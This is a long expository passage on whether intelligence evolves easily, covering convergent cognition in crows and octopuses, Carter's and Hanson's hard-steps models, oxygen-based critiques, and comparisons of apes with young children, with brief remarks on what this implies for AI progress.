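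Maria Tosches of Columbia University thinks Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thinks the results are closer to Karten's view. Later work also limits what "separate origins" can mean. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* concludes that the common ancestor probably already had all the main subdivisions of the pallium, which each lineage then modified differently.

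The case for convergent intelligence doesn't depend much on who was right. The researchers studied chickens, geckos and mice, none of which is known for high intelligence. If chickens and mice both have these circuits, the circuits alone don't make an animal as clever as a crow or an ape. Whatever made crows more intelligent than chickens, and apes more intelligent than mice, must have evolved later and in separate lineages. The 2025 studies strengthen the case by suggesting that much of the earlier evolution of the circuits also happened twice. But they don't explain much about why crows are more intelligent than chickens, because none of them compared the two.

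### What counts as convergence of minds

In *Convergent?*, Cartmill (2017) points out that supposed cases of convergent minds have to be both minds and convergent. To check for convergence, biologists map an ability onto the family tree. If crows and apes have it but lizards, turtles and most other mammals lack it, two separate gains are a simpler explanation than one early gain followed by many losses. The method can also correct the mistake of assuming that two species lack an ability because their common ancestor never had it, when in fact each has lost it.

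Convergence is also stronger evidence in some cases than in others. Powell and colleagues read Gould's tape argument as a claim about how stable evolutionary outcomes are. If so, repeated evolution is good evidence against him only when the lineages started from different conditions. Two closely related lineages may change in the same way because they inherited the same developmental machinery. Powell told Carroll that people have treated all convergence as one phenomenon, when what matters is what caused each repetition. By this standard, octopuses are the strongest evidence against Gould, followed by birds.

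It is harder to establish that two animals have similar minds. Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, point out that simpler mechanisms can often explain flexible behaviour. Betty, for example, may have been applying an ordinary habit of her species to wire, since Christian Rutz and colleagues reported in 2016 that wild-caught New Caledonian crows often bend plant stems when they make tools. However, Mikhalevich and colleagues don't think the simpler explanation should be accepted automatically, and they would also consider a species' ecology and evolutionary history. A crow that depends on finding hidden food in a changing habitat, for instance, has more use for planning than an animal that grazes.

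*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* questions whether these animals converged on a single trait. Brains evolved to control bodies and senses that vary enormously, from an octopus's eight flexible arms to a crow's beak. General intelligence may therefore not be a solution that different lineages reached separately, as birds and bats both evolved wings, though researchers often treat it that way. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* similarly rejects ranking minds on a scale with primates at the top.

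These criticisms are a good reason to be careful with phrases like "ape-level intelligence", including when Güntürkün compares a crow with a chimpanzee. They make it less certain that a crow or an octopus is at an intermediate stage of the same process that produced human intelligence. But they don't undermine the more modest claim that several lineages have independently evolved flexible learning, good memories and some use of tools.

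### Luck the clever animals may share

Selection effects can still distort the evidence from crows and octopuses, because these animals share part of our history. Shulman and Bostrom mention the layout of the solar system and the Earth's geology, which might be unusually favourable to intelligence. More importantly, crows and octopuses inherited neurons from an ancestor they share with us, and neurons may have been extraordinarily difficult to evolve.

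The common ancestor might also have had some less obvious advantage, such as an obscure feature of its early nervous system that made later intelligence possible. Eyes are a precedent. They evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and their development relies on some of the same genes, including *PAX6*. The common ancestor of all animals with eyes already had opsins and these genes.

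To see how this affects the argument, take three hypotheses that seem equally likely at first. The chances in the middle column are invented.

| Hypothesis | Chance that observers find clever animals outside their own ancestry | Probability after finding them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any nervous system can readily lead to crow-like intelligence | 90% | 49.7% |
| Only a very rare type of nervous system can, and observers need that type too | 90% | 49.7% |
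| Each clever lineage needs its own rare stroke of luck | 1% | 0.6% |

Finding clever crows nearly eliminates the third hypothesis but can't distinguish between the other two. Even if the right type of nervous system exists on only one planet in a billion, every observer lives on one of those planets and has a good chance of finding clever animals there. We would need a nervous system that evolved independently of ours to tell the two apart, or a good theory of why some nervous systems can support more intelligence than others.

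Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a poor nervous system design could prevent a better one from evolving if it arose first, because animals with that design could occupy all the ecological niches in which the alternative might have developed. Most planets with animals might then never produce brains beyond a fairly low level, or anyone able to ask why.

How much this matters for AI depends on which parts of the problem engineers have to solve. Shulman thinks early hard steps are less relevant than recent ones, since engineers already have computers and don't need to invent multicellular life. Early neurons are a more worrying case than geology. Computer models of single neurons predict their behaviour impressively well, but Shulman and Bostrom allow that the models could miss something subtle and important.

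The same uncertainty applies at the upper end. A crow's brain might work in a way that suits crows but can't develop much further. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, whose methods are hard to adapt to anything else. If crow or octopus intelligence is like that, its repeated evolution shows that clever animals evolve easily, but not that human-level intelligence does.

### Why the others stopped short

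No other living animal has come close to building a civilization. Shulman concludes that either human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, or our ancestors were lucky in the nervous systems they started with, or there is a hard step between clever animals and us. Such luck can't explain why crows and octopuses stopped short, unless our branch was luckier than theirs. That leaves two main explanations. There may be a barrier that clever animals very rarely cross, or the others may have needed more time, but humans got there first and closed off the opportunity.

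Dornhaus favours the view that there is a barrier between good problem-solving and human-like intelligence. She expects complex life on other planets to include animals that learn, use tools and predict one another's behaviour, but not beings with anything like human intelligence. Powell also thinks there is a barrier but locates it in cumulative culture, since she doesn't believe that individual humans are smarter than dolphins. She thinks cumulative culture depends on perhaps 30 or 40 separate adaptations that happened to come together. Even with these adaptations, she adds, humans had about the same ecological impact as other social carnivores for most of our existence.

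Shulman and Bostrom point out that pre-emption could produce the plateau without a barrier, but it can't explain why no other lineage got there before humans did. For a rough idea of how hard the last step must be, suppose that each of Mussini's eight groups had the main ingredients for cumulative culture for 20 million years before the first civilization, which makes 160 million years of opportunity in total. Suppose also that a group with the ingredients has a constant chance of reaching human-level intelligence, with an average wait of *T* million years. The chance that no group would have got there sooner is then

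$$P(\text{none sooner}) = e^{-160/T}$$

The chance that none of the groups would have taken the last step in those 20 million years is about 1 in 9 million if the average wait is 10 million years, 20 percent if it is 100 million, and 85 percent if it is a billion. If these figures are roughly right, the last step does not usually happen quickly in clever lineages, even though it did in ours. The calculation's weak point is that it assumes the chance of taking the step stayed constant. If the groups were slowly getting cleverer throughout the period, most may have come within reach of the last step only recently, or not at all.

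The case for a barrier would be much stronger if dinosaurs had already been as clever as monkeys. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued for something close to this in *Theropod dinosaurs had primate-like numbers of telencephalic neurons* (2023). The telencephalon is the part of the brain that includes the pallium. She estimated each dinosaur's brain mass from its braincase, and used the relationship between brain and body mass to classify the species as more like a warm-blooded bird or more like a lizard. She then used living animals of that type to convert brain mass into a number of neurons. Birds have far more neurons per gram of brain than lizards do, so this classification greatly affects the result. She concluded that *Tyrannosaurus* had about as many telencephalic neurons as a baboon, and that *Allosaurus*, which lived some 80 million years earlier, had about as many as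 a smaller monkey.

Kai Caspar and colleagues disputed this in *How smart was T. rex?* (2024). They corrected some of the measurements, took account of how the species were related and estimated much lower neuron counts for large theropods. The brains of large reptiles don't fill their braincases, so a cast of the inside can make the brain look much bigger than it was. They also argued that neuron counts are a poor guide to how an extinct animal behaved, even when the counts are accurate.

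If Herculano-Houzel were right, meat-eating dinosaurs would have had monkey-like numbers of neurons for about 80 million years without producing a civilization. Her critics seem to have the better case, because her estimate depends so heavily on which living animals one compares the dinosaurs with. Even if she were right about the neurons, it would be hard to know how much the dinosaurs' brains held them back, because small arms like those of *Tyrannosaurus* might also have been an obstacle.

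The most useful evidence would show whether the other clever lineages were still improving when humans appeared. If there is a barrier, they should have levelled off, however early they reached it. Lineages that only lacked time should still have been improving, and those that started earlier should generally be further along. Dated series of fossil braincases from a single group would help, especially alongside tests of its living species. An ability found in every living branch probably goes back to their common ancestor, and if no branch has added much to it since, the group has probably levelled off.

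The evidence so far is mixed. If Mussini is right that parrots have had their abilities for 30 to 40 million years, their intelligence seems to have levelled off. But relative brain size rose faster in some dolphins than in hominins over the last ten million years, so dolphins don't seem to have reached a limit, at least in brain size. They may instead be held back by difficulty handling tools. Shulman and Bostrom note that most of the clever animals have something they can use to handle tools, with whales and dolphins as the possible exception.

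## What the timing of evolution says about difficulty

If a barrier separates clever animals from human-level intelligence, the dates of evolutionary events might help to locate it. A hard step is an event that intelligence requires but that takes longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable, so most planets never get past it. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) gives the example of rolling two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws but counts as a hard step with only a dozen.

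### Carter's coincidence

The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the idea in 1983 to explain a coincidence. Humans appeared when the Earth was nearly 5 billion years old, and the Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years in total. These times differ by only a factor of about two. Either could easily have been thousands of times longer than the other, because the Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics and the time evolution takes depends on biology.

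Carter considered how long intelligence would take to evolve, on average, if planets stayed habitable forever. There are three possibilities:

- **Much less than the Sun's lifetime.** We should then find ourselves on a young Earth. If the average were 100 million years, with the same chance every year, the chance of still waiting after 4.5 billion years would be *e*^(−45), or about 1 in 35 billion billion.
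- **About the same as the Sun's lifetime.** Two unrelated processes would then have to match by luck.
- **Much more than the Sun's lifetime.** Nearly every star would then burn out before intelligence evolved. But observers can exist only around the exceptions, and they would typically find that much of their star's life was already over.

Carter chose the last, because it makes the coincidence unsurprising. He concluded that intelligent life is very rare.

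Shulman and Bostrom explain that this argument is strong only if you start with a very broad range of possible average waits. If you give equal probability to each factor of ten between a million years and 10^16 years, our late arrival roughly eliminates the three below a billion years. Of the remaining seven, one is close to the Sun's lifetime and six are longer, so the probability of hard evolution is about 86 percent. If your range stops at 100 billion years, the probability is only 50 percent. The argument also relies on the self-sampling assumption, and anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption will resist its conclusion.

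### Hanson's locks

Hanson worked out what a history containing several hard steps should look like. He imagined someone who has one hour to pick five locks in order, by trial and error and without remembering which combinations have failed. Each lock has one more dial than the last, so it takes ten times as long to open on average. He considered only the attempts in which all five locks are opened in time.

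| Lock | Usual average | Average among those who succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 2 | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left over | | 14 minutes |

The two easy locks take about as long as usual. The hard locks all take about the same time as one another, even though the last is a hundred times as hard as the third. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would be true even if one of the locks took a million years on average.

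The reason is that a very hard lock is almost exactly as likely to open in the first minute as in the last. If the average wait is *a*, the probability density of waiting a time *x* is

$$\frac{1}{a}e^{-x/a} \approx \frac{1}{a} \quad \text{when } x \text{ is much smaller than } a$$

For several hard steps in sequence, every schedule therefore has a probability density of about 1/(*a*₁*a*₂…*a*ₙ). Making a step harder makes every successful schedule rarer by the same factor. So if all *n* steps happened before a deadline *T*, every schedule that fits is equally likely. This is the same as choosing *n* moments at random between 0 and *T* and assigning them to the steps in order.

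The chance that one random moment falls before time *t* is *t*/*T*, so the chance that all of them do is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps done by } t \mid \text{all done by } T) = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

If *t* is 4.5 billion years, roughly the Earth's present age, and *T* is 5.6 billion, then 1.1 billion years remain before the brightening Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing as early as we did is (4.5/5.6)^7, or about 21 percent.

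The *n* moments also divide the window into *n* + 1 gaps, including the one at the end, which all have the same average length. The time the Earth has left is therefore a rough guide to the usual gap between hard steps.

| Hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as we did | Average time left at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 billion years |
| 2 | 65% | 1.9 billion years |
| 5 | 34% | 0.9 billion years |
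| 20 | 1.3% | 0.3 billion years |
| 100 | 1 in 3 billion | 0.06 billion years |

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that our history can't contain hundreds or thousands of hard steps. This limits how much luck the observation selection effect can hide, and means that the effect can't have sped up the evolution of intelligence uniformly over the last few billion years.

The exact number of hard steps is much less certain. Carter first estimated one or two, because he thought the Earth would stay habitable for another 5 billion years. When climate models cut this to about one billion, he raised his estimate to between four and eight. He thought five fitted best if life began on Earth, or six if it began on Mars. Watson (2008) preferred four. But these estimates rest mostly on a single date, and by the formula above, that date is only about twice as likely with five hard steps as with one.

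Changes to the model can tighten or loosen the limit. Shulman and Bostrom note that it tightens if some of the past was a fixed delay, such as the time microbes needed to build up oxygen in the air. With a delay of a billion years, the figure for seven steps falls from 21 percent to (3.5/4.6)^7, or 15 percent. Catastrophes that undo earlier steps loosen the limit, for the same reason that they make successful sequences of steps faster.

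### The last six million years

The same reasoning can test whether a hard step separates us from chimpanzees. Carter suggested in 1983 that one does, calling it "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Shulman and Bostrom think the model allows at most one hard step since the split. Yudkowsky thinks the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* was too short for even one.

Suppose a hard step became possible at the human-chimp split six million years ago. If it happens at some point while the Earth is habitable, it is equally likely to happen at any time in the 1,106 million years between the split and the end of habitability. The chance that it happens in the first six million years is 6/1,106, or about 0.5 percent. For an easy step with an average wait of 5 million years, the chance is 1 − *e*^(−6/5), or about 70 percent.

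The short interval therefore favours an easy step by about 130 to 1. The chance of two hard steps since the split would be about 1 in 34,000, which is why Shulman and Bostrom are confident that there was at most one. A single hard step is very unlikely on these numbers, but still possible. Someone who initially thought a hard step 1,000 times as likely as an easy one would still think it about eight times as likely.

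Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to the roughly 50 million years since our ancestors were about as clever as mice. A hard step that became possible then would have had a 4 percent chance of happening by now, and he calls one such step in that period improbable but not quite impossible. He thinks evolution's path from chimpanzee-like minds to ours was about as smooth as it looks, and that selection effects hide very little difficulty there.

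### When did the clock start?

The 130 to 1 figure assumes that the step first became possible at the split, which is probably wrong. In Carter's later version of the argument, the step before large brains is the origin of animals, about 600 million years ago. If large brains became possible then, the wait was 600 million years out of 1,700 million. The chance of a hard step coming that early is about 35 percent, so our date would not be surprising. Much of the disagreement between Carter and Yudkowsky is about when large brains first became possible.

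| Step became possible | Chance that a hard step comes as early as ours |
| --- | --- |
| 6 million years ago | 0.5% |
| 20 million years ago | 1.8% |
| 50 million years ago | 4.3% |
| 100 million years ago | 8.3% |
| 600 million years ago | 35% |

If apes had minds like a chimpanzee's long before the human and chimpanzee lineages split, they could have taken the step to human intelligence long before then too. Orangutans share many of the chimpanzee's abilities, and their ancestors separated from ours roughly 15 million years ago, so it is plausible that the step was already possible 15 or 20 million years ago. If the ancestors of dolphins or parrots could also have taken it, it might have been possible as much as 100 million years ago, by Mussini's dating of the clever groups.

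If apes could have taken the step earlier, that is also evidence against it being very easy. If they could have taken it 20 million years ago and the average wait was 5 million years, there was only a 2 percent chance that it would take so long. An average wait of tens of millions of years would fit better than a much shorter or much longer one.

Another reason not to start the clock at the split with chimpanzees is that the choice of date depends on which of our relatives survived, not on how hard the step was. We use that date only because chimpanzees are our nearest surviving relatives. If they had died out, we would measure from the earlier split with gorillas. If Neanderthals had survived, we would measure from less than a million years ago.

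Suppose ape-like animals lived on a planet for 500 million years, with new lineages constantly branching off and dying out, before one lineage took a hard step. Its descendants would probably still have a living cousin whose lineage split from theirs only a few million years earlier. If they counted only the time since that split, they would conclude that the step was easy, even though apes had been failing to take it for 500 million years.

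So the test should measure how long any animals capable of the step had existed, including extinct ones. Mussini looked for earlier candidates and found none, so this still seems to be a small part of the time available on Earth. If that is right, the evidence still points against a hard step after the ape level, but a chance of 2 to 8 percent is much weaker evidence than a chance of 0.5 percent.

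Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's work on catastrophes suggests how a hard step could have happened quickly. Suppose ape-like lineages last 10 million years on average before they die out, and each new one has to start again. Lineages that took a hard step would then have done so fairly young, 45 percent of them within six million years. But most planets with observers would have had many failed ape-like lineages before the successful one, and the fossils show no such series on Earth.

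### Luck that causes no delay

All these calculations assume that evolution keeps trying for a step until it succeeds. *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps* calls such steps try-try steps and contrasts them with try-once steps, in which a system settles permanently into a state that either allows further progress or doesn't.

A try-once step fails if, for example, a poor nervous system design spreads first and shuts out better ones. If only one planet in 1,000 avoided this dead end, evolution there would continue at its ordinary pace, and the inhabitants would find no delay in their past. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that their timing argument therefore can't detect such dead ends.

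The six-million-year test is evidence against the late accident as an anthropic explanation of our rapid evolution, at least if the accident could only have happened after the human-chimp split. It is almost no evidence for or against the favoured lineage, because that lineage was lucky in its starting conditions.

Yudkowsky thinks a step that was hard for evolution need not be hard for engineers. Even if an evolutionary step below the level of mice made planets with mice 10^50 times rarer, people might find it easy, or they could study mice and copy what they found. He also uses the hard-step model to predict that if some obscure step is hard for AI as well, many different AI systems should get stuck at about the same point, below mouse-level general intelligence. Once one system got past that point, progress to the human level might be quick. He had little confidence in this prediction,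 and in 2013 he saw no particular sign that AI was stuck.

### Estimating the difficulty itself

Carter and his successors assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose up to four transitions and estimated how long each would take on average. The four are the origin of life, complex cells (those with a nucleus), sexual reproduction and intelligence.

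They assumed that each transition became possible once the previous one had happened, and then had a constant chance of happening each year. To assume very little about the average waits, they gave equal probability to every factor of ten between about five minutes, the time in which fast bacteria divide, and 10^19 years. They then updated on the observed dates, correcting for the selection effect by dividing the probability of those dates by the probability that all the transitions would happen before the Earth became uninhabitable.

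To illustrate the correction, suppose a single transition took 4 billion years on a planet that stays habitable for 5 billion. The next table compares how well different average waits predict that date, with an infinitely long wait set at 100 percent.

| Average wait | How well it predicts the date |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion years | 0.3% |
| 1 billion years | 9% |
| 5 billion years | 71% |
| 50 billion years | 97% |
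| 1,000 billion years | 99.9% |

The date is strong evidence against a short average wait, but we can't use it to tell a long wait from a far longer one. Very long waits would look very unlikely without the anthropic correction, because almost no planet would complete the transition in time, but the correction means they remain possible however long they are.

The table below gives the probability that a planet like Earth has more than the stated chance of completing all the transitions in time. A chance of 1 in 10^24 would mean roughly one success among all the stars in the observable universe.

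| Transitions | More than 1 in 100: before using the dates | After | More than 1 in 10^24: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 94% | 68% |
| Life, complex cells and intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 84% | 30% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 71% | 11% |

With all four transitions included, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give an 89 percent probability that the chance is 1 in 10^24 or lower. If so, we would probably be alone in the observable universe.

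The result depends heavily on both the dates and the starting range. Even before using any dates, the four-transition model gave only an 18 percent probability that a planet like ours has more than a 1 in 100 chance of producing intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that the range's upper limit of 10^19 years is arbitrary. But they calculate that with three transitions, the limit would have to fall to about 40 billion years before the model gave even a 10 percent probability that intelligence has a better than 1 in 10 chance of evolving. They think so low a limit is unreasonable.

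They take enormous waits seriously because some transitions, perhaps including language, might need a specific combination of parts that are useless separately. If a transition needs 50 particular yes-or-no features at once, a random try succeeds about once in 10^15. As with the late accident, this matters only if there is no gradual route. Because we don't know whether one exists, they include waits longer than the age of the universe in their range. That is defensible for the origin of life, which happened before natural selection existed, but harder to defend for intelligence, since crows, octopuses and apes all seem to have useful intermediate forms of it.

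Their result also does not support a hard step between apes and humans. In the four-transition model, the wait for intelligence starts with the evolution of sexual reproduction, which they date to 1.2 billion years ago. The wait therefore covers everything from the first animals to the first cities, and nearly all of it passed before apes existed.

They also tried a version in which land vertebrates couldn't evolve until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and intelligence couldn't evolve until land vertebrates appeared about 340 million years ago. This made fast transitions more plausible, but the probability that intelligence had less than a 1 in 10^12 chance of evolving was still more than 60 percent. Accepting the self-indication assumption changes the result far more, because it rules out extremely slow transitions.

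Charles Lineweaver, the critic of Jerison's charts, reviewed the paper in *A Lonely Universe*, published in Inference. In a letter in Inference, Hanson wrote that Lineweaver seems to accept the low estimate for the Earth but not the conclusion that intelligence is rare elsewhere, since life on other planets may not go through the same transitions. Hanson disagreed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reasonably answer that if there were a much easier route to intelligence, most observers would have taken it, and we should expect to find that route in our own past.

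### Waiting for oxygen

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reject the starting point of Carter's argument, which is that it is hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed if intelligence evolves quickly. They reply that geologists can point to several possible reasons, and the best known is oxygen.

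The early atmosphere contained almost no oxygen. Microbes that release oxygen by photosynthesis changed this, but the level did not rise permanently above a trace until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. It settled near today's level only about 400 million years ago.

| Development | Oxygen required, relative to today | When the air probably became suitable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | by 2.2 billion years ago |
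| Animals | 0.1–1% | disputed, but not before about 2.4 billion years ago |
| Humans | 53–59% | about 400 million years ago |
| Open fires | 88% | about 400 million years ago |

On these figures, people could have survived on Earth only during the last 9 percent of its history. Mills and colleagues propose that the important transitions happened when they did because the environment had only recently begun to allow them. On this view, there may have been no hard steps.

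They also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. Biologists long thought that complex cells had turned captured bacteria into permanent photosynthetic structures only once, in the ancestors of algae and land plants. Then biologists found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised it as a second case.

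Mills and colleagues apply this to human intelligence too, suggesting that it may have evolved several times among hominins before our species took over the niche and drove the others out. But hominins are so closely related that this would be weak evidence about the whole route from the first animals. Mills and colleagues also doubt that we could recognise the traces of an industrial civilisation from hundreds of millions of years ago.

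A lack of oxygen is a good explanation for why intelligence didn't evolve in the first 4 billion years, but it doesn't explain the next 400 million, when animals had enough oxygen and still none built a civilization. If human-level intelligence took 50 million years on average once there was enough oxygen, the chance of waiting at least 400 million years would be about 1 in 3,000. Something else must have delayed it, such as a hard step, a slow build-up of earlier innovations or the small number of suitable lineages.

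If the window for evolving intelligence opened 400 million years ago, though, our timing is much harder to reconcile with several hard steps. The window has another 1.1 billion years left, so we arrived 27 percent of the way through it. The chance of arriving that early is 27 percent with one hard step, 7 percent with two and 2 percent with three.

Carter had already considered oxygen in 2007. He noted that if astronomy or geology had delayed complex life until about a billion years ago, his estimate would go back to one or two hard steps. But he thought biology was the more likely cause of the delay. Sexual reproduction may have led to more varied life, which buried more carbon and so left more oxygen in the air. In that case, the rise in oxygen was a consequence of a hard step and can't replace it as the explanation for the delay.

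### Hanson's reply and the spacing of the steps

Hanson's *Life Without Hard Steps?*, last updated in February 2025, grants that any one of the transitions might have been delayed until the environment allowed it, but objects that this leaves the overall pattern unexplained. The major transitions are spread fairly evenly through the Earth's history, and the usual gap between them is about as long as the time the Earth has left. Hard steps predict both. Without them, Hanson thinks, the match between the usual gap and the time left would be a remarkable coincidence.

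The even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems. Gaps between hard steps are equal on average, but in any one history they should vary a lot, like the gaps between random points on a line. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. The longest gap between them is only two or three times the shortest. Four gaps between random points would be that even only about 10 percent of the time. The record is more regular than we would expect under the hard-step model, perhaps because people who list great transitions tend to choose ones that are well spread out.

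Hanson's point about the time left is stronger. Mills and colleagues can explain why we didn't arrive before there was enough oxygen, but not why oxygen took most of the Earth's habitable lifetime to build up. They suggest that oxygen may rise faster on some planets and too late, or never, on others. If it usually rises too late, we are still a lucky exception, though the luck was in geology. They accept that a version of the hard-step model would still hold in that case, and they don't claim to have disproved Carter's version either.

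Hanson also asks why the universe looks empty if intelligence evolves so readily. A very large obstacle would then have to lie between a civilization like ours and one that spreads visibly through space, and he complains that Mills and colleagues don't explore this. They attribute the apparent silence to astronomers having searched very little of the sky so far.

### How astronomers and biologists could test this

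Telescopes that analyse the atmospheres of distant planets may help settle the dispute. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life should be rare even on planets much like Earth. If life is easy but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, many planets should have atmospheres like early Earth's and very few should have much oxygen. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen and signs of technology should both be common on planets that are old enough.

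Snyder-Beattie and colleagues propose a test involving red dwarfs, small stars that can last a trillion years, about 200 times as long as the Earth stays habitable. With *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all grows with the *n*th power of the time available. A red dwarf's planet would therefore be 40,000 times as likely as ours to produce intelligence with two hard steps, and 1.6 billion times as likely with four. Yet we live around a larger, short-lived star. They infer that planets around red dwarfs must be less suitable for complex life, by a factor of more than 10,000. Researchers could check this with climate models or observations.

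They also predict that the origins of life and of complex cells will continue to seem to require extraordinary luck. If biologists find an easy route to either, or evidence that either happened twice, that transition was probably not a hard step. Mills and colleagues want geologists to establish which conditions each transition needed and when the Earth first met them. If a transition followed soon after its conditions appeared, it was probably easy.

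Most of these tests concern steps that happened long before apes existed. For the step from apes to humans, the most useful evidence would be fossils or comparisons of living species that show when chimpanzee-like abilities first evolved. If those abilities evolved only 10 million years ago, a hard step after that would have had less than a 1 percent chance of happening by now. If several lineages had them 100 million years ago, the timing is much weaker evidence that the last step was easy.

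## What separates humans from chimpanzees, and whether it could recur in AI

The dates make a very hard step after the ape level unlikely, but they don't show what changed. The individual human brain may be far better than a chimpanzee's, or it may be only moderately better, with most of our power coming from knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations. Which explanation is right matters for AI because better brains might keep producing similar gains, whereas a species can start accumulating knowledge only once.

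The ideal experiment would raise people without any culture and compare them, as adults, with apes. Nobody can do that, so researchers test children too young to have absorbed much culture.

### Apes and young children

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports the best-known comparison, in which 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half did the same 16 tasks. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries and were 10 years old on average. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school.

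Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, and six concerned other individuals. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same amount in both. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from others, the children should have led mainly in the social tasks. These are the percentages of correct responses:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
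| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Physical average | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' gaze and intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| Social average | 74 | 36 | 33 |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the human advantage starts with social learning, and that the rest of our distinctive thinking develops from what children learn through it.

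The result is less clear-cut than the averages suggest because a few trials have a large effect on them. Learning from a demonstration was tested in only three trials, yet it accounts for about two-thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees. Without it, the average gap shrinks from 38 points to 20. The tie in the physical tasks depends partly on a single trial, using a stick to reach a reward, in which chimpanzees succeeded 74 percent of the time and children 23 percent. Without that trial, the children's physical average is higher, at about 73 to the chimpanzees' 67.

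The children also did better in the three other tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be an improvement in reasoning, which fits the chimp-to-human argument better than a special ability to copy would.

Age is a bigger problem, because a child of two and a half has years of brain development ahead, while many of the chimpanzees were close to adulthood. Adult humans could be much better at physical reasoning, even without culture, despite the tie between young children and these chimpanzees. Wobber (2014) found that children already outperformed other apes in social tasks at age two and had increased their lead by age four. This confirms that the social advantage appears early, but not that all later advantages come from it.

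The tests may also be too coarse to detect differences in general intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons got results largely comparable to those of apes. If the tests hardly separate macaques from chimpanzees, which have far larger brains, then a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that the two have equal general intelligence.

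Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object to the social comparisons because the children grew up with European styles of interaction and the captive apes did not. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, add that many captive apes lost their mothers young, and warn against treating the performance of traumatised or deprived animals as the upper limit for their species. But they report that contact with humans usually seems to improve apes' social learning, so captivity could bias the results in either direction. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that it mattered whether an ape's partner was a human or another ape.

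### An ordinary primate brain, only larger

Neuron counts might show whether the human brain is a new kind of brain. According to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, humans have about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the human figure could be from 61 to 99 billion, which would be 2.2 to 3.5 times the chimpanzee estimate.

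*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected for a primate brain with that many neurons. The ratio of cortical neurons to neurons in the rest of the brain is also as expected, and it isn't the highest among primates. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* similarly finds that humans have about as many cortical neurons as expected for a primate brain of that size.

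Both sides can use these findings. Yudkowsky's defenders can say that making an ordinary brain three times as large, perhaps with better wiring, was enough to produce a civilization. Defenders of the cultural explanation can say that a threefold increase is far too small to explain the difference between fishing for termites with sticks and building spacecraft, so most of that difference must have another cause. Counting neurons can't settle this because it leaves out how they are connected.

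### Culture in other animals

Biologists usually define culture as behaviour that is typical of a group and depends on learning from others, and by this definition it is common among animals. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (Whiten and Rutz, 2025) cites evidence from all the main groups of vertebrates and, at least in laboratories, from insects. For example, one or two humpback whales on one feeding ground began smacking the water with their tails to herd fish, and over 26 years the habit spread to 241 of the 653 whales that researchers could identify.

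Cumulative culture, in which improvements build up over generations, is more demanding. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) describes it as a ratchet that can eventually produce something no individual could have invented alone.

Until recently, researchers thought only humans had cumulative culture. *The evolution of the concepts of ‘primate culture’ in Western science* (2026) reports that several now disagree. One group reviewed 50 years of observations of Japanese macaques that wash sweet potatoes, and concluded that the monkeys have at least a simple form of it. Whiten and Rutz also discuss tentative evidence from the migrations of bighorn sheep. These cases involve improvements to a single habit, rather than one invention making another possible.

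Experiments show that chimpanzees can pass on a technique they didn't find for themselves. In one that Whiten and Rutz describe, getting food out of a box took two steps, and no chimpanzee worked them out alone. The researchers introduced one procedure to one group and a different procedure to another. Each procedure spread through its group, then to a second group and a third. This makes it hard to treat the 10 percent score in Herrmann's test as the limit of what chimpanzees can learn from others. But the researchers supplied the techniques, so the experiment doesn't show that chimpanzees would have improved them.

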